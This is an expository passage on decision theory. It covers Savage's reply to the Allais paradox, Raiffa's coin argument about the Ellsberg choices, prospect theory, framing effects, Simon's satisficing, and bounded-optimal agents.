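Each option has the same odds as in Allais's version. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) breaks Savage's reasoning into steps. If the winning ticket is between 12 and 100, his choice makes no difference in either question, so he can ignore those tickets. On tickets 1 to 11, A is identical to C, and B is identical to D. Both questions therefore come down to whether he would give up a gift of $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. Savage thought this conclusion had a claim to be objective, but the answer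 was a matter of "purely personal taste". He preferred the gift, so he still preferred A to B but now preferred C to D. He wrote of this reversal, "I have corrected an error".

A bolder person could follow the same steps and choose B and D. The table only rules out choosing the riskier option in one question and the safer option in the other.

Savage knew that calling a preference an error sounds odd, and he offered an everyday example. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 considers adding a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41. The difference seems trifling next to such sums. Then he reflects that if he already owned the car, he would certainly not spend $93.85 on a radio for it, and he realizes that he was about to make a mistake.

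Dietrich and colleagues think the same psychological mechanism operates in both cases. The gap between 89% and 90% looks smaller than the gap between nothing and 1%, just as $93.85 looks smaller when added to the price of a car. But they point out that Savage never explains why the comparison with nothing is the correct one. One could equally say that people worry too much about small sums and see them in proportion only when they buy something large. Economists often say this about people who turn down favourable small gambles.

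### What one person's change of mind can prove

Savage's argument works as reasoning. Dietrich and colleagues test it against the philosopher John Broome's account, in which people reason by moving consciously from attitudes they already have to new ones, by steps that seem right to them. Savage would rather have C than D if the winning ticket is between 1 and 11, and otherwise doesn't mind which he has. The winning ticket may be between 1 and 11, so he would rather have C. None of these steps involves axioms or claims about what rationality requires, so someone who has never heard of decision theory could follow them.

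However, the argument leaves Savage with two contradictory preferences, the new one for C over D and the old one for D over C. He has to give one up, and the argument does not determine which. The new preference rests partly on his gut reaction to the first eleven tickets, just as the old one rested on his gut reaction to Allais's percentages. Savage simply found himself dropping the old preference. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that he did so because he approved of the table as a way of seeing the problem. His approval is hardly surprising, since his whole theory describes choices using such tables.

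They also look for a mistake in Savage's original answer and find none. Allais had stated every prize and probability, and nothing suggests that Savage misread them or acted against his better judgement. At most, he had not considered the problem in another way. Someone else could study the tickets, feel drawn to C, and still go back to D, as most of the violators did in a small experiment that the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky published in 1974. Savage's reversal therefore shows that a person can reason his way into obeying the sure-thing principle, but not that people who don't follow him are wrong by their own standards.

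The objection that Mongin raised against Samuelson, that the argument works only if the prizes fall on convenient tickets, applies to Savage's table too. He credits the economist Ole Hagen with raising it first, in 1972. In Hagen's table, D pays on tickets 91 to 100 instead of 2 to 11, with the same odds. Call this version D*. Savage would answer that only the odds matter, so D and D* are equally good. But this is an additional assumption. Someone could take C over D after studying Savage's table and D* over C after studying Hagen's. If that person is also indifferent between D and D*, the three preferences form a circle:

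C is better than D, D is as good as D*, and D* is better than C.

The person can escape the circle only by changing one of the choices, caring which tickets win even when the odds are the same, or giving up transitivity. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) therefore suggests refocusing the dispute between Allais and Savage on transitivity and on the principle that only the odds of each outcome matter.

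Savage was more lenient towards another apparent violation. His theory implies that free information can never make a decision worse, yet some people refuse it. In the second edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) discusses a sick man who would rather not know whether his illness is fatal, because the knowledge would ruin the time he has left. Savage suggests that we might praise this man's rationality, since information that seems free may do him great harm, although he concedes that this interpretation may look forced. Here he saves the theory by redescribing the outcome, without asking the man to change his preference. He could have treated his own answers to Allais the same way, by counting the regret of losing a certain fortune as part of the outcome, but he changed his preference instead.

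### Raiffa's coin

The main argument that the Ellsberg choices are errors came from Howard Raiffa, in a comment published alongside Ellsberg's 1961 article. Raiffa used a coin to turn unknown odds into known ones. Ellsberg's example has two urns, one with an even mix of red and black balls and the other with an unknown mix. Correctly guessing the color of a drawn ball wins $100.

1. Suppose that you would rather bet on the known urn than on either colour from the unknown urn.
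2. Suppose also that, in the unknown urn, you like a bet on red at least as much as a bet on black.
3. Now let a fair coin choose your colour in the unknown urn. You should not like this better than simply betting on red, because the coin gives you either that bet or one you like no better.
4. But the coin gives you exactly an even chance of winning, whatever the mix. If 80 of the balls are red, for example, your chance is half of 80% plus half of 20%, which is 50%.
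5. The coin toss is therefore as good as a bet on the known urn. Since a bet on red is at least as good as the coin toss, it is also at least as good as a bet on the known urn, which contradicts the first step.

A coin flip also provides an argument against the usual choices in the 90-ball urn. Suppose one package gives you bet I if the coin lands heads and bet IV if it lands tails, while another gives you bet II on heads and bet III on tails.

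| Ball drawn | Package with I and IV | Package with II and III |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Wins on heads | Wins on tails |
| Black | Wins on tails | Wins on heads |
| Yellow | Wins on tails | Wins on tails |

If you prefer I to II and IV to III, the first package gives you the bet you prefer however the coin lands. Yet whichever colour is drawn, both packages give you an even chance of $100, so it seems inconsistent to prefer one to the other.

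Someone who dislikes ambiguity can reject the third step because it relies on independence, which does not hold under Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule in cases like this one. Under that rule, you may prefer the coin toss to either bet because it protects you against an unfavourable mix. The same reply works for the two packages, because a coin can cancel the differences between bets that you would rank differently on their own. Raiffa's argument therefore assumes independence, which Ellsberg's choosers reject.

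Still, if you can choose your colour by tossing a coin, you seem to have no reason to pay extra for the known urn. A defender of Ellsberg can answer that once the coin has landed, you are holding a bet on one colour from the unknown urn, which is just what you wanted to avoid. The coin protects you only if you judge the bet before the toss. In many real decisions you can bet only one way, so a coin offers no protection at all. A patient who is offered an untested drug cannot toss a coin between betting that it will work and betting that it will fail.

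Ellsberg made a different reply in his doctoral thesis, objecting that Raiffa's rearrangement of the urn problems had suppressed important information. Zappia reports that Raiffa had shown his experimental subjects the problems in a rearranged table, much as Savage had rearranged Allais's questions, and that people who at first violated the axioms then complied with them. Raiffa based his view that people needed training on this result. The economist William Fellner, who had published a similar criticism of Savage in the same issue, got different results. He wrote to Savage in 1962 that many very intelligent people still disliked unknown odds even after hearing an impartial account of both sides.

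These reports describe how particular audiences responded to particular explanations. People who change their answers after an expert shows them a table may have discovered an error, or they may have deferred to the expert or the table, and Raiffa's sessions do not distinguish between these possibilities.

### Savage's doubts in private

Savage did not publicly join Raiffa's attack. His letters, which Zappia studied in the archives, show that he was less sure of the answer than his published work suggests. In March 1962, after a long discussion with Ellsberg, he told de Finetti that Ellsberg was intelligent but blind to some aspects of the subject. He added that there might be "a grain of truth" in Ellsberg's argument and that he found it hard to think clearly about it himself. Two months later he told Fellner that Ellsberg's ideas did not improve on Savage's own theory as a norm. That month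 Ellsberg sent Savage his thesis, describing it as "really a 400-page letter to you".

Savage himself had considered that a person might have no exact probabilities. While drafting a joint paper with de Finetti in 1961, he objected that they seemed to be claiming that enough effort could always remove the imprecision. He found that he could not put anything like an exact probability on total war in the near future, for example. In the paper, they compared an undecided person to a committee whose members hold different opinions. In 1964 Savage told de Finetti that it now seemed to him "somewhat exaggerated" to claim, as they had repeatedly, that anyone who does not act on a definite set of probabilities risks an unnecessary loss.

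Zappia attributes Savage's public silence partly to his priorities. Savage was trying to persuade hostile statisticians to start every analysis from a definite set of prior probabilities, and admitting that these were sometimes vague would not have helped. He also had no better theory to offer. Fellner had called it arbitrary to say that people are not entitled to dislike unknown odds. Savage asked him which of the theory's assumptions he found arbitrary, and added that an assumption could be unsatisfactory without being arbitrary. He said he already made more realistic assumptions in practice but didn't know how to build a mathematical theory on them.

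In a letter to Ellsberg, de Finetti largely sided with Raiffa, but he added that maximizing expected utility was "not a moral law" and that people could have many reasons for not following it in particular cases.

The two men who had done most to establish the theory were therefore more cautious than Raiffa about the people who violated it in Ellsberg's examples. But Raiffa's verdict became the accepted one. The two men's letters stayed private, and Ellsberg left academic life for military analysis and did not publish his thesis until 2001.

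### From errors of judgement to errors of choice

In the 1970s, psychologists gathered much more evidence for interpreting the violations as errors. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky summarized their early work in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), whose subtitle, *Heuristics and Biases*, became the name of the research program that followed. They proposed that people judge probabilities using a few mental shortcuts, such as relying on how easily examples come to mind or how closely a case resembles a stereotype. These shortcuts usually work well but also lead to predictable errors.

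Kahneman and Tversky asked students about two hospitals, a larger one with about 45 births a day and a smaller one with about 15. The students had to say which hospital would have more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies were boys. Most thought the numbers would be about the same. The smaller hospital would have about 55 such days a year and the larger one about 25, because small samples tend to differ more from the average.

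A student who gives the wrong answer has made a mistake, whatever the student's tastes or attitude to risk, because the answer follows from the laws of probability and facts about births. Kahneman and Tversky could therefore study wrong answers as psychologists study optical illusions, using the failures to learn how the system works. They also held judgements to a stricter standard than Savage did. Savage asked only that a person's probabilities be consistent with one another, and Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that consistent probabilities can still conflict with everything else the person believes. For example, a gambler who thinks that a run of reds makes black more likely may bet consistently and still be wrong about the roulette wheel.

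Allais's questions have no answer of this kind, because the chooser already has the correct probabilities and only has to decide which option is better. To call choices errors, as well as judgements, Kahneman and Tversky therefore needed a separate standard for choices, which they took from expected utility theory.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979) describes how people choose between gambles. They divide the process into two phases. People first edit the options, for example by rounding the odds, setting aside parts that the options share, or treating outcomes as gains and losses from some reference point. They then evaluate what remains. For a gamble that pays x with probability p, y with probability q and otherwise nothing, the usual formula is:

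value = π(p) × v(x) + π(q) × v(y)

This resembles expected utility, but v and π both differ from their counterparts in that theory.

The function v gives the value of a change from the reference point, which is often what the person has now, whereas economists usually applied utility to total wealth. It flattens in both directions, so the difference between gaining $100 and $200 feels larger than that between gaining $1,100 and $1,200, and likewise for losses. It is also steeper for losses than for gains. Losing $100 hurts more than winning $100 pleases, so most people turn down an even chance of either. The flattening makes people cautious about gains but willing to take risks to avoid losses. They tend to prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but would rather face an 80% chance of losing $4,000 than lose $3,000 for certain.

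The function π turns each probability into a decision weight, which measures how much the probability counts in the choice. Impossible outcomes get a weight of 0 and certain ones a weight of 1. In between, small probabilities get too much weight and moderate and large ones too little, so the weights for a chance and its complement usually add to less than 1. Certain outcomes therefore count disproportionately more than probable ones, which Kahneman and Tversky called the certainty effect.

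They used it to explain their own version of Allais's problem, with prizes in Israeli currency. The first question offers 2,400 for certain or a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second offers a 34% chance of 2,400 or a 33% chance of 2,500. Most people take the certain 2,400 in the first question, which means:

v(2,400) > π(0.66) × v(2,400) + π(0.33) × v(2,500)

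and so:

[1 − π(0.66)] × v(2,400) > π(0.33) × v(2,500)

In the second question, most people take the 33% chance of the larger prize:

π(0.33) × v(2,500) > π(0.34) × v(2,400)

Put the last two lines together and divide by v(2,400):

1 − π(0.66) > π(0.34)

The weights for 66% and 34% must therefore add up to less than 1. In expected utility theory the weights are the probabilities, which add up to 1, so the two choices cannot occur together.

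The certainty effect has limits as an explanation. Mongin considers it too loosely defined to test precisely. He contrasts it with the common consequence effect, which experimenters can state in algebra and vary systematically. In the common consequence effect, people switch their choice when an outcome that both options share gets worse. They do so in some cases where neither option is certain, such as Morlat's guillotine lotteries.

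Kahneman and Tversky also judged the behaviour they described, writing that such departures from expected utility "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences", such as inconsistency, intransitive preferences and the choice of dominated options. They added that people normally correct these anomalies when they notice them, but often have no opportunity to notice. Dietrich and colleagues find this remarkably close to what Savage said about himself, except that Savage described how he made the correction.

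The argument from dominance is weaker than it looks, at least against Allais's choosers. The 1979 formula does permit violations of dominance. If π gives a 1% chance more than half the weight of a 2% chance, a person applying the formula may prefer separate 1% chances of $100 and $99 to a single 2% chance of $100, although the second gamble is plainly better. Kahneman and Tversky had to assume that people discard obviously inferior options while editing. In a 1992 revision they removed the problem by weighting the chance of doing at least as well as each outcome, as Buchak's rule does. The revised theory still produces the Allais pattern but never selects a dominated option, so a person can show the pattern without violating dominance.

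The weights in the revised theory also capture something close to what Allais called "security in the neighbourhood of certainty". With the curve that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for gains, raising the chance of winning from 99% to 100% adds about 0.09 to the weight, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds about 0.009. Buchak's formula has the same form as the revised theory for gambles that involve only gains. Buchak holds that the weights may express a reasonable attitude to risk, whereas Kahneman and Tversky, in their 1979 paper, treated the effects of the weights as anomalies. Choices that fit the formula support both accounts equally well, so prospect theory's success in describing choices cannot show whether those choices are mistakes.

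### Framing effects

The most developed argument for keeping description and norm apart is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986). They list four principles behind expected utility, which they rank by how hard they are to reject:

- Cancellation: ignore any outcome that the options share. The independence axiom and the sure-thing principle are versions of this.
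- Transitivity: the same condition as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.
- Dominance: if one option is at least as good in every respect and better in some respect, choose it.
- Invariance: different descriptions of the same options should not change your choice.

Many theorists had rejected cancellation, and some had given up transitivity, but everyone accepted invariance as a norm. Tversky and Kahneman then presented evidence that people systematically violate even invariance. A theory that describes behaviour accurately must allow for these violations, so it cannot also be an adequate norm, which must forbid them. Relaxing an axiom or two, as critics of expected utility had done since Allais, would not produce a theory that does both.

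One of their examples comes from a study of treatments for lung cancer. Some people read how many patients out of 100 survive, and others read how many die:

| Wording | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 90 live through treatment, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five | 100 live through treatment, 77 are alive after one year and 22 after five |
| Mortality | 10 die during treatment, 32 die within one year and 66 within five | None die during treatment, 23 die within one year and 78 within five |

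The two rows give the same facts, since 90 survivors out of 100 means 10 deaths. Yet 18% of people preferred radiation when they read about survival, and 44% when they read about mortality. Choosing radiation over surgery removes an immediate risk of death, which seems more important when described as a fall from ten deaths to none than as a rise from 90 survivors to 100. The wording affected experienced doctors as much as patients.

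Different people read the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves outright, but the gap between their answers is large enough that many people's preference must have depended on the wording. No attitude to risk can justify this, because the risks are identical. It is very hard to deny that this is an error, since a patient might reasonably choose either treatment but has no reason to switch just because the doctor counts the dead instead of the living.

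It does not carry over directly to Allais's questions, because the options differ. Option A makes you rich for certain, and option C most likely leaves you with nothing, so someone who takes A and D has not given different answers to the same question. The two questions look the same in Savage's table once tickets 12 to 100 are covered up, but those tickets are the only difference between them. Treating them as irrelevant relies on cancellation, the principle that Tversky and Kahneman ranked as the easiest to reject. By contrast, people can recognize that 90 survivors and 10 deaths are the same result without accepting a disputed axiom.

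Another of their experiments suggests a way to test whether people accept a principle. They offered two lotteries, one of which was slightly better in every respect. When the layout made this obvious, everyone chose the better lottery. When a second layout merged some entries without changing the odds, 58% chose the worse one. These people evidently accepted dominance but failed to see that it applied. Savage's table makes cancellation just as easy to see, so if people accepted that principle in the same way, the table should have ended the disagreement in Slovic and Tversky's experiment, but it did not.

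Some choices in Allais-type problems nevertheless reflect a framing effect. In the 1979 paper, Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between a 20% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 3,000, and most chose the 4,000. They also described the choice as a two-stage game. Players had a 25% chance of reaching the second stage, where they would receive either 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000, and they had to choose before the game began. The overall odds were the same, because 80% of 25% is 20%, but now most people chose the 3,000. The word "certain" seems to have attracted them, although the prize was certain only if they reached the second stage.

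Anyone who accepts that only the overall odds matter should give the same answer to both versions. This does not favour expected utility, because a chooser who follows Buchak's rule and evaluates each gamble as a whole also does so, and may still show the Allais pattern when 3,000 really is certain. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the way gambles are described can make people more or less likely to show the pattern, but it is no evidence that the pattern itself is a mistake.

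Ellsberg's bets differ too, in how much the chooser knows about them. Thirty of the 90 balls are red, and anywhere from none to 60 are black. Describing both bets as a one-in-three chance gives the black bet a probability that the chooser doesn't claim to have, whereas describing outcomes as deaths instead of survivors adds no facts. Treating a preference for the red bet as a framing effect therefore assumes that vague and exact odds are interchangeable whenever the best guess is the same, which Ellsberg challenged.

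### A division of labour

Historians have found that Kahneman and Tversky inherited expected utility as a norm and did not test it. Earlier experimenters had shown that many people violate the theory, but several of them, including Tversky in his work with Slovic, had also recorded how subjects responded to arguments on both sides, hoping to learn something about the norm. Mongin traces the break to Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, which dropped this part of the work, and he describes Tversky's change of mind as dramatic. He also cites the historian D. Wade Hands, who found that Kahneman and Tversky not only specialized in behaviour but also left questions about the norm to expected-utility theorists.

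Heukelom adds that behavioural economists rediscovered Allais as a forerunner because they shared his readiness to test axioms directly against observations. They thus combined his method with his opponents' standard of rationality. Allais had used his example to ask what a rational man may choose, whereas they used it to measure how far real people fall short of Savage's answer.

The arrangement suited both psychologists, who needed a fixed standard to identify biases, and expected-utility theorists, who could accept any number of experimental violations without giving up the theory. Zappia notes that Kahneman still maintained in 2003 that his findings were not meant to question expected-utility theory as a norm. It is less clear how firmly he and Tversky believed that violations are errors. Dietrich and colleagues suggest, in an earlier version of their paper, that the 1979 verdict may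 have been a tactical concession by psychologists who were attacking economic theory and did not much care about norms at the time. They add that Kahneman sometimes resisted the word "error" when critics of the program used it.

Later writers relied more heavily on the verdict that violations are mistakes. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein argued for policies that steer people away from bad decisions, to make them better off "as judged by themselves". Dietrich and colleagues object that a policymaker who finds an inconsistency still doesn't know which of the inconsistent choices to correct. They argue that the policymaker must find a particular slip that the person would acknowledge, such as a misread number or a lapse of attention. They found no such slip in Savage's original answers to Allais.

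The statistician Glenn Shafer challenged the division of labour in *Savage Revisited* (1986), published in the same year as Tversky and Kahneman's paper on framing. By then, he wrote, it was widely believed that violations had no bearing on Savage's argument about how people should choose. Shafer replied that the argument depends on factual assumptions that experiments had refuted. He proposed that people often construct their probabilities and preferences while analysing a problem. On this view, calculating expected utilities is a way of arguing by analogy, in which people compare their own problem to that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. The comparison may be convincing in some cases, but in others a different argument may be better.

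## The case that maximization is the wrong standard for limited reasoners

People have limited time, information and computing power. Some critics of the view that the paradoxes show human error argue that, given such limits, no real mind could maximize expected utility, so maximization is a poor standard for judging real minds. They call good decision-making within these limits bounded rationality.

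A defender of bounded rationality can accept that an ideal reasoner should maximize expected utility and still deny that people reason badly when they do something else. On this view, human shortcuts are evidence of how intelligence works when thinking takes time and effort. Allais and Ellsberg did not rely on this argument. They had in mind people who understand the problem perfectly, have thought it over and still break the axioms.

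### Settling for good enough

The argument goes back to *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) by Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who became one of the founders of AI. Simon pointed out that the usual theory requires a chooser to put a value on every possible outcome, rank all of them, and know how likely each one is under every option. He saw no evidence that people do these computations, or could do them, when a choice is at all complex.

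Simon estimated that the next 16 moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, can unfold in about 10²⁴ ways. A player cannot compare them all, but can look for a clearly winning position and then check how the opponent might prevent it. When Simon tried this on two positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

Such a player looks for a good move instead of the best one. Simon came to call this satisficing, a Northumbrian word for "satisfying" (Brighton and Gigerenzer, *Homo Heuristicus*, 2012). A satisficer sets an aspiration level, the lowest result that counts as good enough, and takes the first option that reaches it.

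Simon's main example is someone selling a house. Suppose that one buyer turns up each day for three days and is equally likely to offer $140,000, $160,000, $180,000 or $200,000. The seller can't go back to an offer after refusing it, and must sell by the third day. A maximizer works backwards. The third day's offer will be $170,000 on average, so on the second day the seller should accept only $180,000 or more. That makes the last two days worth $180,000 on average, so on the first day only an offer of $200,000 is better than waiting. The whole plan earns $185,000 on average. Satisficers with different aspiration levels do as follows:

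| Aspiration level | Average price |
|---|---|
| None: take the first offer | $170,000 |
| $160,000 for two days, then anything | $179,375 |
| $200,000 for two days, then anything | $183,125 |
| $200,000, then $180,000, then anything | $185,000 |

The last seller does as well as the maximizer. As Simon expected of real sellers, this seller starts with a high price, watches the offers and lowers the price if necessary. Even a seller with a badly chosen aspiration level gets more than half of the possible gain over taking the first offer.

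Simon's central claim was that people generally know neither the chances of future offers nor the costs of further search, so they need a way of choosing that works without this information. He anticipated the objection that a satisficer is just a maximizer who counts the cost of searching. In an appendix, he derived a seller's best acceptance price for each day, which equals what the seller can expect to get by waiting. But the seller needs nearly complete information about the chances of future offers to calculate this price.

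Simon did not discuss Allais's questions, but his rule of looking for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory produces half of the Allais pattern. If 100 million francs is satisfactory and winning nothing is unsatisfactory, the rule favours A over B. Neither C nor D qualifies, so the rule does not settle the second question, and a chooser who then picks the larger prize will take D. Simon also noticed something like ambiguity aversion. He gave students and friends a problem in which one option led to either a very large profit or ruin, with odds they could not compute. They disliked it so much that they tried to invent safer alternatives that the problem did not allow.

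He separated two questions that people who see the paradoxes as human error tend to merge: how an organism should act given its limits, and how to extend its abilities so that its actions look more rational "from the mountain-top of a more complete model". He hoped that answers to the first would also help engineers design computers, by suggesting approaches to problems far too large for exact calculation.

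### Small worlds and large ones

Savage put a limit on his own theory. He summed up its approach with the proverb "Look before you leap" and the opposing approach with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it". The first requires a person to list every possible state of the world and every consequence of every act, and then choose one plan for all of them. He thought that even planning a picnic this way was beyond human power.

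*Making decisions in large worlds* defines a small world as one in which you can always look before you leap, and a large world as one in which you will come to some bridges that you could not have crossed in advance. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), the economist Ken Binmore reports that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use his theory outside a small world. Binmore complains that modern followers of Savage nevertheless treat the theory as the rational way to make every choice.

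Most important decisions are made in large worlds. A patient considering an untested drug may suffer a side effect that no doctor has thought of, and people can't assign a probability to a possibility they haven't thought of. The patient is in a harder position than someone facing Ellsberg's urn, who doesn't know the probabilities but can list the possible mixes. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) makes the same point about learners, who in a large world have not anticipated everything that might matter and may need new concepts as well as new data.

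John Kay and Mervyn King's 500-page book *Radical Uncertainty* uses such cases as the basis for an attack on the axiomatic approach. Savage's son answered them in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020) by quoting his father's proverbs. The reply is fair to Savage, who said from the start that his theory applied only in small worlds. But his son also concedes a good deal to the critics, because if the theory has that limit, departing from it in a large world is not obviously a mistake.

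Allais's questions, however, describe a very small world, with three prizes and exact odds. Ellsberg's 90-ball urn is small too, with only 61 possible mixes of black and yellow. The restriction of Savage's theory to small worlds therefore does not justify the usual answers to either problem, though it does affect how much one can infer from them. Someone who has learned to distrust quoted odds may carry the habit into a laboratory where the odds are exactly as stated, and so violate the axioms there while choosing sensibly elsewhere.

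### When ignoring information helps

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have spent decades studying which simple rules work where. They call a rule ecologically rational if it suits the environment in which people use it. For example, a fielder who watches a ball and runs so that the angle of gaze stays constant will arrive where the ball comes down, without having to calculate its path from its speed, spin and the wind. Brighton and Gigerenzer report that bats, birds and dragonflies also keep a constant angle when they pursue prey.

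In their earlier review *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that such rules can make judgements more accurate by ignoring information, as well as saving effort. An early demonstration was a competition that Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein published in 1999. As Collins describes in *Heuristics and the bias-variance trade-off*, it covered 20 environments, from school dropout rates to the fertility of fish. The task was to say which of two objects scored higher, such as which of two schools had the higher dropout rate.

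One competitor was a rule called Take the Best. It goes through the clues in order of how reliably each has pointed to the right answer, stops at the first clue on which the two objects differ, and ignores the rest. Another was multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together. The researchers fitted each method to half of the objects and tested it on the other half:

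| Method | Clues used, on average | Correct on the first half | Correct on the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the Best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fit the known cases better but predicted new ones slightly less accurately. The researchers had turned numerical clues into yes-or-no ones, which discarded detail that regression could have used. Still, a rule that ignored two thirds of the clues predicted new cases at least as well as one that used them all.

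The reason lies in how prediction errors arise. Statisticians divide a method's average error into three parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far off a method's predictions are on average, across all the samples of data it might have learned from. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict.

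Suppose a bakery sells 54 loaves on an average day, and daily sales have a variance of 100, so they typically differ from the average by about 10 loaves. One manager uses a rule of thumb and always predicts 50. Her squared bias is 4² = 16, and her variance is zero. Another manager predicts the average of the sales so far. He has no bias, but after n days his variance is 100/n. This is 25 after four days, so the rule of thumb is more accurate, but it falls to 10 after ten days, when his predictions are more accurate. A method that weighs many clues must estimate more from the same data, so its predictions vary more when data are scarce.

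This refutes the idea that more information and computation always improve a judgement. It does not show that people with simple rules can outperform an expected-utility maximizer, because regression is not expected-utility maximization. A third manager might start with probabilities for the bakery's average sales, centred on 50, and revise them every evening. She would rely mostly on the rule of thumb in the first few days and mostly on the sales figures later. Gigerenzer's supporters can reply that in a large world nobody knows which probabilities to start with. But the rule of thumb has a similar weakness, since it works only if someone had reason to choose 50 instead of 80.

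Gigerenzer also rejects consistency as a test of good reasoning. He, Hal Arkes and Ralph Hertwig have argued that there is little evidence that inconsistent choices harm people.

### Can an experiment show that people are irrational?

On one common interpretation, the heuristics-and-biases experiments have what *Reason and Rationality* calls "bleak implications": ordinary people lack the competence to reason well about many problems and have to rely on error-prone shortcuts. The Oxford philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981) that no experiment could establish this.

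Cohen argued that we find the standards of good reasoning by collecting people's considered intuitions about particular cases and working them into a consistent system, much as linguists derive English grammar from native speakers' sense of which sentences sound right. A speaker who stumbles over a sentence does not show that English speakers lack a grasp of the grammar. Cohen thought that the system that best fits people's intuitions describes their underlying ability to reason and is also the only standard available for judging their reasoning, so the ability cannot fall short of the standard. When people's answers in an experiment seem wrong, an illusion may have misled them, or they may never have learned the relevant mathematics. Otherwise, on his view, the experimenters have chosen the wrong standard or misapplied the right one.

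If Cohen is right, then people who calmly persist in choosing A and D provide evidence against the independence axiom. Allais wanted to draw a similar conclusion, but from the choices of prudent experts rather than ordinary people. But intuitions about Allais's questions can conflict, as Savage's did, and Cohen's method doesn't determine which one to give up. It may also count some errors as rational, since some gamblers stand by their mistaken ideas about runs of reds even on reflection.

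The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West replied to Cohen with data in *Individual Differences in Reasoning* (2000). They found that a person's mistake on one problem often helps predict that person's answer to the next, which would not happen if wrong answers were random slips. They also found that on many problems people with higher cognitive ability give the standard answer more often. Random slips therefore cannot account for most of the wrong answers. Stanovich and West accepted that some problems may exceed a person's capacity, and that it is then unfair to call the answer irrational.

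Their result is stronger evidence against Cohen's view that the departures are slips than against Allais's view. Someone who sincerely disagrees with the independence axiom will also depart from it repeatedly, so we cannot tell from consistent departures alone whether a person disagrees with the axiom or has a defect in reasoning.

Damnjanović (2026) objects to calling such debates "rationality wars" because the different approaches are not essentially opposed. That is reasonable about the experimental findings, since the two sides seldom dispute what people chose, but they do disagree about whether a given choice was a mistake.

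### Choosing a program instead of an action

Computer scientists found a way to account for these limits and still keep maximization. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), agree with Simon that the classical standard is impossible to meet. Computing a choice takes time, so perfectly rational agents exist only in trivial environments. A chess program that searched every line to the end would find the right move, but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Having the program first work out how long to think does not solve the problem, because that calculation also takes time and is often harder than the original one.

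Russell and Subramanian propose looking for the best program instead of the best action. Take a machine M, a set of environments E and a utility function. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the program l that makes this quantity as large as possible:

V(l, M, E) = the expected utility of what happens when M runs l in E

A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must perform best when the consequences of being slow are counted. A personal computer cannot play perfect chess, but at least one of the programs that fit on it has the highest expected score under tournament rules.

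One of the paper's examples is a machine that sorts mail. It must read each address before the next letter arrives, or it will jam. Suppose it has three ways to read an address, with numbers taken from a simple example in the same paper. The fast one takes 2 seconds and has an expected reward of 0.2, the medium one takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and the slow one takes 7 seconds for 0.7. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment within ten seconds, and when it does, the machine acts on the best reading it has completed.

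| Program | Calculation | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Medium | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Slow | 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Fast, then medium | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Fast, then slow | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 | 0.21 |

The slow method reads addresses best, but a machine that relies on it will too often have no answer in time. If letters always arrived eight seconds apart, the slow method would be the right choice.

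A bounded-optimal program need not contain any utilities or probabilities, and its individual choices may violate the axioms. If the utilities of nothing, 100 million and 500 million francs in Allais's problem are 0, 1 and 1.05, a maximizer takes A over B (expected utility 1 against 0.995) and C over D (0.11 against 0.105). A crude program that takes a guaranteed fortune when one is offered, and otherwise goes for the largest prize, takes A and D, losing 0.005 in expected utility on the second choice. If these were the only two programs available, and the computation for an exact comparison reduced utility by more than the crude program loses, the bounded-optimal agent would run the crude program and show the Allais pattern.

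In the same example, a loss of 0.005 is equivalent to giving up a half-percent chance of 100 million francs, which was worth about $1,400 on average in Allais's day, and the arithmetic needed to avoid that loss takes a few minutes. People who choose A and D in a quick laboratory session for small prizes may be sensibly saving effort, but those who still choose them after studying Savage's table have already done the thinking and save no effort. Limited computing power therefore cannot justify the deliberate violations that Allais and Ellsberg described. Any defence of them has to rest on the attitudes to certainty and ambiguity that the two men thought reasonable.

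Russell and Subramanian thought that Simon had described real decision-makers well but had given no general method for designing a limited agent. They expected their own standard, strict bounded optimality, to be hard to achieve for anything but simple agents, so they also defined a looser version. Roughly, a program meets the looser version if, running on a machine some fixed number of times faster, it would match any rival running on the original machine, at least in complex environments.

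### People as makers of good use of limited minds

Lieder and Griffiths, in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), apply the same idea to human psychology. They suppose that people tend to use the mental strategy with the highest value of:

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental effort

People do not calculate this themselves. Lieder and Griffiths think that people have simple rules that suit their usual problems, and that these rules come mostly from evolution and learning. Satisficing can then be a form of maximization. They cite a proof that, for certain problems in which gathering information uses time or other resources, the best available strategy is to take the first option above a suitable aspiration level.

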